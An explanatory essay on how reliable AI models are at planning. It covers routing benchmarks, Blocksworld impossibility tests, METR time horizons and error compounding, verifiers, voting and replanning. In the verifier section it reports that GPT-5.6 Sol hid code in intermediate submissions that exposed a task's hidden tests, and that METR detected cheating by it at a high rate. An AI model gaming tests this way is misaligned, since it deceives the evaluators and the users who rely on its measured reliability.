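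*LimoBench* also tested GPT-6 Luna with a different set of tools, which let it query a database of the same city but had no routing function. The model's accuracy on the distance questions fell from 100% to 0%, so its perfect score had depended on the routing service. This doesn't prove that it couldn't find a route through a map it was given, since here it would have had to extract the streets from the database first.

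Using the service still takes a little planning. The model has to look up both places before it can request a route, and the user may not use the names on the map. For example, one question refers to "the hotel inside PMU". PMU stands for Purdue Memorial Union, which is labeled "Purdue Student Union" on the map. On 12 questions with wording like this, GPT-6 Luna scored 95.8% after brief reasoning and 100% after long reasoning. It made about five to eight tool calls per question, so it was planning how to get the answer while the service worked out the route.

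The distinction doesn't matter to a user who just wants to arrive, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know what the model will do when no such service exists, such as when it plans how to run a laboratory.

The 2024 study had the opposite problem, because Gemini could link users to Google Maps but its written directions didn't come from Google Maps. A user who saw the link might reasonably have trusted the directions beside it.

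### Valid routes, shortest routes and no route

A single accuracy figure also may not show what counted as a correct answer. On the town map, A-C-D-F is a valid route from A to F but far from the quickest. No street leaves F, so if a user at F asks for the way back to A, the correct answer is that there isn't one. Finding a valid route, finding the quickest route and recognizing that no route exists are different tests, and a model could do well on one and badly on the others.

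*GridRoute* (2025) separates some of these scores. It calls a route compliant if it runs without a break from the start to the destination, feasible if it also avoids every obstacle, and optimal if it is as short as the route found by Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. Most of the tests described here measure only one or two of these properties. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, so Gemini's score of 245 solved problems doesn't measure how often it found the shortest plan. They write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding shortest plans.

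Gemini's approach to Blocksworld shows how far apart the first two scores can be. The model often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. Suppose four blocks are in one stack, and the goal is to have the top block on the table and the other three left as they are. The shortest plan is one move. Taking the whole stack apart takes three moves and rebuilding the lower part takes two, so the longer plan has five. Both plans are valid. The longer method works on any Blocksworld problem without comparing alternatives, so it is a policy that needs no search. Producing a very long valid plan may therefore require great accuracy but little search.

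Recognising that no plan exists is a separate ability, which a test with only solvable problems can't measure. Valmeekam and colleagues took 100 Blocksworld problems and added a requirement to each that made it impossible. With ordinary names, o1-preview correctly called 27% of them impossible. It gave an empty plan without explanation for 19% and a full plan, which couldn't work, for the other 54%. With random names, it recognised only 16% as impossible.

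Sometimes the model produced a strange argument for a bad plan. In one case, the argument was that a condition should count as met at the end of the plan because it had been true earlier, even though it no longer was.

Earlier models almost never called a problem impossible, and they never did so when it was solvable. With random names, o1-preview wrongly called 69 of 600 solvable problems (11.5%) impossible, and it correctly identified 16 impossible ones. About four out of five of its claims that no plan existed were therefore false in this collection. With ordinary names it never called a solvable problem impossible, so a user could have trusted that answer, but could not have assumed that a problem was solvable just because the model didn't call it impossible.

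Newer models are better at a related task. In one part of *MindTopo*, a model looks at a picture of a maze and has to name exactly which marked points can be reached from a given place. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 10.7% of 300 questions right, GPT-5.6 Sol got 33.0% and GPT-6 Astra got 70.7%. Misreading one wall can make the whole answer wrong, so the models may do better if they are given the maze as text.

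## How reliable a plan must be before someone acts on it

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30 of 45 delivery problems, or 67%. That rate would be fine for suggesting which way to walk but far too low for routing a driverless lorry. A benchmark score doesn't include how much the user gains from a right plan or loses from a wrong one.

A user needs a plan to be right often enough under the conditions she is likely to meet. Explaining a system's behaviour by a goal requires that its answers keep leading to the goal when conditions change. Suppose one program gives correct directions from A to F on 99% of ordinary mornings but on only 3% of mornings with a closed street, much as the shortest-path taxi model failed after detours. Another is right on 60% of ordinary mornings and 58% of mornings with a closure. The first program is the better guide in a town where streets rarely close, but the goal of reaching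 F explains the second program's answers better than the first's.

If streets close on a share r of mornings, the first program is right 0.99 − 0.96r of the time and the second 0.60 − 0.02r. The second is right more often only when r is above about 41%. The two demands differ less in long plans, because something will probably change along the way. If each step has a 2% chance of a surprise, a three-step route has a 94% chance of avoiding surprises, and a 200-step project has less than a 2% chance.

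### When acting pays

Let b be the gain from acting on a right plan, compared with ignoring it, and let c be the loss from acting on a wrong one. If the plan is right with probability p, acting gains on average

p × b − (1 − p) × c.

This is positive when p × (b + c) is greater than c, so the user should act when

p > c / (b + c).

Suppose a tourist asks a chat assistant which way to walk to the museum. A right answer saves her four minutes of looking for a street map, and a wrong one wastes a minute before she notices and turns round. Her threshold for following the directions is 1 / (4 + 1) = 20%, so she should follow an assistant that is right 67% of the time. Suppose instead that a haulage firm asks for a short cut. A right answer would save it £10, but a wrong one would send a lorry under a low bridge and cost it £10,000. The threshold is then 10,000 / 10,010, or 99.9%. If the directions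 were right 99% of the time, the firm would lose about £90 per trip on average.

The p in this rule is the probability that this particular plan is right. Gemini's 67% is an average over problems of very different sizes, so a user who can tell easy problems from hard ones could act on some plans and ignore others. The rule also treats one loss of £10,000 as equal to ten losses of £1,000, which is wrong for a firm that the larger loss would bankrupt.

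Often the user can also check the plan before acting. If a check takes k in money or time and always catches a bad plan, checking gains p × b − k on average. This beats acting unchecked when k is less than (1 − p) × c, and beats doing nothing when k is less than p × b. With 99% accurate directions, the firm loses £90 on average if it acts unchecked, but gains £4.90 on average if it first makes a £5 phone call about the bridge. For the tourist, checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than 20 seconds.

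### Errors over many steps

A plan with more steps has more places to go wrong. Suppose each step is right with probability s and errors are independent. The first two steps are both right with probability s × s, and a plan of n steps is entirely right with probability

p = sⁿ.

A system with 99% accuracy per step gets all 32 steps of a plan right about 72% of the time. To get all 32 right 99% of the time, it needs about 99.97% accuracy per step, or one error in roughly 3,200 steps. To meet the haulage firm's threshold, it could make only one error in 32,000 steps.

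By the same formula, a small gain in accuracy per step lets a system complete much longer plans. At 99% accuracy per step, a system has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests with short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

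Real errors are rarely independent, however. If a model misreads the map on one 32-step trip in 100 and gets every turn on that trip wrong, it is right on 99% of steps and 99% of trips. If the same 32 errors fall on 32 different trips, it is still right on 99% of steps but on only 68% of trips. So even when accuracy per step is known exactly, the reliability of the whole plan remains quite uncertain.

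Some errors do little harm. For example, a driver who goes straight from A to B instead of through C arrives one minute late. Drivers can also notice errors and recover from them. If a driver corrects nine errors in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the 32-step trip succeeds 97% of the time.

Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so the models only had to carry out the plan. They made more mistakes when the text so far contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before answering reduced it.

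This effect matters when a system is supposed to recover from errors, but it doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, which has no first error to cause others. Suppose the driver makes and corrects an error at step 10, with 22 steps left. Assuming she still corrects nine in ten errors, the chance of a later uncorrected error is about 2% if her error rate stays at 1%, and about 10% if the first error raises it to 5%.

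### A constant chance of failure

Nobody can count the steps in most real tasks, so researchers often measure a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An AI model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, mainly because models had become more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes.

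A time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, and the model may finish them much faster than a person would. The tasks also require more than answering planning queries, since the model has to carry out its plan with software tools.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the way success falls as tasks get longer. In each minute of human working time, an agent has the same chance of making an error that ruins the task. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon, T₅₀, is its half-life:

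success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t / T₅₀).

Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the success rate is 80%, is therefore ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/700 of it.

We can use this model to convert the reliability a user needs into a maximum task length. If an agent has a five-hour half-life, a user who needs 20% reliability can give it tasks of up to 11.6 hours, while one who needs 99.9% can give it tasks of up to 26 seconds.

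Ord also calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon will reach a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every four months, the delay would be about two years.

The model fits if a task consists of many parts that must all succeed, and Ord took the fit as a hint that the agents of the time weren't very good at recovering from mistakes. The people METR timed succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. From that, the model would predict about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord noted that people might be better at correcting earlier errors, or that the figures might combine results from strong and weak workers.

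### What METR's curve can show

On its original set of tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The prediction was closer for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, compared with a predicted 19.

METR doesn't assume a constant chance of failure. It fits a logistic curve, which for a 50% horizon h has the form

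success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The number β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58. This slope is gentle, so the model fails on some short tasks and succeeds on some very long ones.

The choice of curve matters most to people who need high reliability. If we extend the logistic curve to 99%, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of about seven seconds, while Ord's formula with the same 50% horizon gives about four minutes. Both figures are extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The tasks would also have to be nearly perfect. METR (2026) noted that if faulty tasks kept every model's score at or below 98%, every model's estimated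 99% horizon would be zero.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a gentle slope in the curve cannot establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same slope. According to Zhao, Ord now concludes that agents' failure rates probably do decline in this way.

For example, suppose half the tasks have a half-life of ten hours and the other half have a half-life of one hour. The agent succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks, and nearly all of its ten-hour successes are on the easier kind. If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would succeed on only 3.6% of ten-hour tasks (0.72, before rounding, to the tenth power). The average failure rate across tasks therefore seems to fall over time, even though the rate is constant within each task.

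Running the same task several times helps to separate these explanations. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, it succeeds on half of all runs, and two runs of the same task both succeed about 42% of the time, rather than the 25% we would expect if it had a 50% chance on every task.

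Zhao used this kind of agreement to reanalyse METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. For five frontier models on the original task set, the analysis rejected a falling failure rate. These results depend on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and on METR's newer task set they also depend on how METR obtained the human times. So it is still unclear whether relying on an agent becomes safer or more dangerous as a task goes on.

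### The latest horizons and real work

Recent horizon estimates are longer but much less certain. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Even so, its estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there are few very long tasks and that METR often has to guess how long they would take people. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model had also solved some of the hardest tasks, which makes it hard to put an upper limit on its ability.

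METR then added Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and scored the model's attempts to cheat. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

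Mistakes matter less in METR's tasks than in many real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the measure partly by citing limits that METR acknowledges, including that very few of its tasks penalise a single mistake. In the rest, an agent can try something, see an error message and try again, so its success rate may be a poor guide to the haulage firm's problem.

The figures AI companies publish about their own work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. If agents had the same constant failure rate per hour on every task, doubling the length would have cut 46% to 21%. The kind of work seems to matter as much as its length, since agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% that involved writing code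 for running models.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from such company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview reached 80% success on tasks of four hours, and Naam calculates that extrapolations from that benchmark are 33 to 41 times higher than the company figures.

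Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten still leaves a three- to fourfold gap. When someone is deciding whether to rely on an agent at work, its record on similar tasks at that workplace is therefore better evidence than a benchmark horizon.

### Checking a plan before using it

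A *verifier* is a separate procedure that checks whether a proposed plan works. With a sound verifier, the user gets either a plan that works or no plan at all, so the loss c from acting on a wrong plan largely disappears from the calculation.

Checking a plan is usually easier than finding one. If a driver can take either of two streets at each of 30 corners, there are more than a billion possible routes, but checking one takes only 30 lookups. Good route-finding programs avoid trying every route, but nobody knows a method that is fast for all planning problems.

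Checking that a route is the quickest takes more work than checking that it exists, but the planner can make this easy too by also returning the shortest time to F from each corner. Suppose it returns A-C-B-F, with times of 5 minutes from A, 4 from C, 2 from B and 7 from D. The verifier checks once for each street that the time claimed at its start is no more than the time it takes to travel the street plus the time claimed at its end. The street from A to B takes 4 minutes, and 5 is no more than 4 + 2, so it passes. The other five streets pass too. This shows that no route from A to F takes less than 5 minutes, without the verifier having to compare any routes.

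*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system built on this difference. A language model suggests a plan, and a set of critics examines it. Some critics are ordinary programs, such as the plan checker VAL. If a critic finds a fault, the system adds the fault to the prompt and the model tries again.

GPT-4 solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld problems with up to 15 rounds of criticism, but only about 10% when the researchers disguised the names in the problems. The critics were just as good in both cases, but critics can only choose among the plans they receive.

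Retrying also helps less than it might seem. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, three attempts and a perfect verifier would give a success rate of 87.5%. But if it always solved a third of the tasks, never solved another third and had a 50% chance per attempt on the rest, three attempts would give only 62.5%.

A verifier checks the plan against its own description of the world. If that description omits the closure of the street from C to B, the verifier will approve A-C-B-F. It may also approve some bad plans by mistake. These mistakes matter most when good plans are rare, and the same is true of human reviewers' mistakes. If the verifier passes every good plan and 5% of bad ones, and only 1% of the proposals are good, 17% of the plans it approves are good. Repeating the loop until a plan passes doesn't raise that percentage.

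Models can make this worse by exploiting faults in the verifier. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with METR's standard agent software.

### Voting on each step

For some tasks, a system can reduce errors by running the model several times on each step and taking a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tried this on the Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and their system made all of them correctly.

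Each call to the model dealt with a single move. The system kept sampling answers until one led the next by a fixed number of votes, k, and threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong. If there are only two possible answers and each vote is independently right with probability s, the winner is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − s) / s)^k).

With 99% accuracy per move before voting (s = 99%) and a lead of three votes, the system makes about one error in a million moves, so it has a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle. A lead of four votes raises this chance to 99%. Without voting, the system would have practically no chance.

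The result shows that errors don't have to build up over a long task, but it is weak evidence that the model could plan one. The prompt contained the strategy for the puzzle, so the model only had to apply it to the current arrangement of disks. Few real projects have a known procedure for every step, or steps that people can state and judge separately.

Voting can also make a model less accurate. Suppose a model at C tends to choose the shortest next street, and gives the right answer, B, 40% of the time. If the system waits until one answer leads by three votes, it picks B only 23% of the time. Voting reduces random errors, but it makes an error more likely if the model already makes it more than half the time.

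### Replanning after something goes wrong

Replanning corrects errors after they happen instead of preventing them. Suppose a driver takes a wrong turn 1% of the time, notices at the next corner, and loses four minutes each time. A 32-turn trip then takes about 1.3 minutes longer on average, whereas without replanning 28% of trips would fail. Because the system no longer needs 99.97% accuracy at each step, replanning is the easiest remedy for many everyday tasks.

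Replanning works only if the driver notices the error and can still reach F without too much delay or damage. On the town map, a driver who turns from C to D by mistake still reaches F, but four minutes late. If a lorry hits a bridge, replanning can't undo the damage. An agent has to check steps that nobody can undo, such as sending money or demolishing a wall, before it takes them. It can still use replanning for the rest, but its owner needs to know which steps can be undone.

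### Whose reliability it is

A user deciding whether to act on a plan needs to know how reliable the whole system is, including the verifier and any retries. Someone who wants to know what the model itself can do has to work out how much of that reliability comes from the other parts.

One way to tell how much of the planning a model does when a verifier checks its answers is to replace the model with a program that can't plan. Suppose a model finds the quickest route from A to F, A-C-B-F, 30% of the time, and a perfect verifier checks up to ten attempts. The system succeeds 97% of the time. A program that picks a street at random at each corner finds that route a quarter of the time, so with the same verifier it succeeds 94% of the time, and the model has added very little. But if a route has 32 corners with two streets at each, and only one route is right, the random program has about one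 chance in four billion per attempt. A model that finds that route 30% of the time is doing nearly all of the planning, even though the verifier catches its mistakes.

Test scores for general models also depend on the surrounding software. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one software layer and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral layer, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A customer whose product includes the first layer can reasonably rely on the 99.9% score if her tasks resemble the puzzles. The 62.7% score is better for comparing the model with others tested on the neutral layer.

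The division is less clear when a model writes its own verifier. A chat model with access to a programming tool might write a short program that adds up the minutes, run it on A-B-F and A-C-B-F, and recommend the second. Replacing that model with the random program would also remove the verifier, so in this case the reliability that comes from checking belongs to the model.
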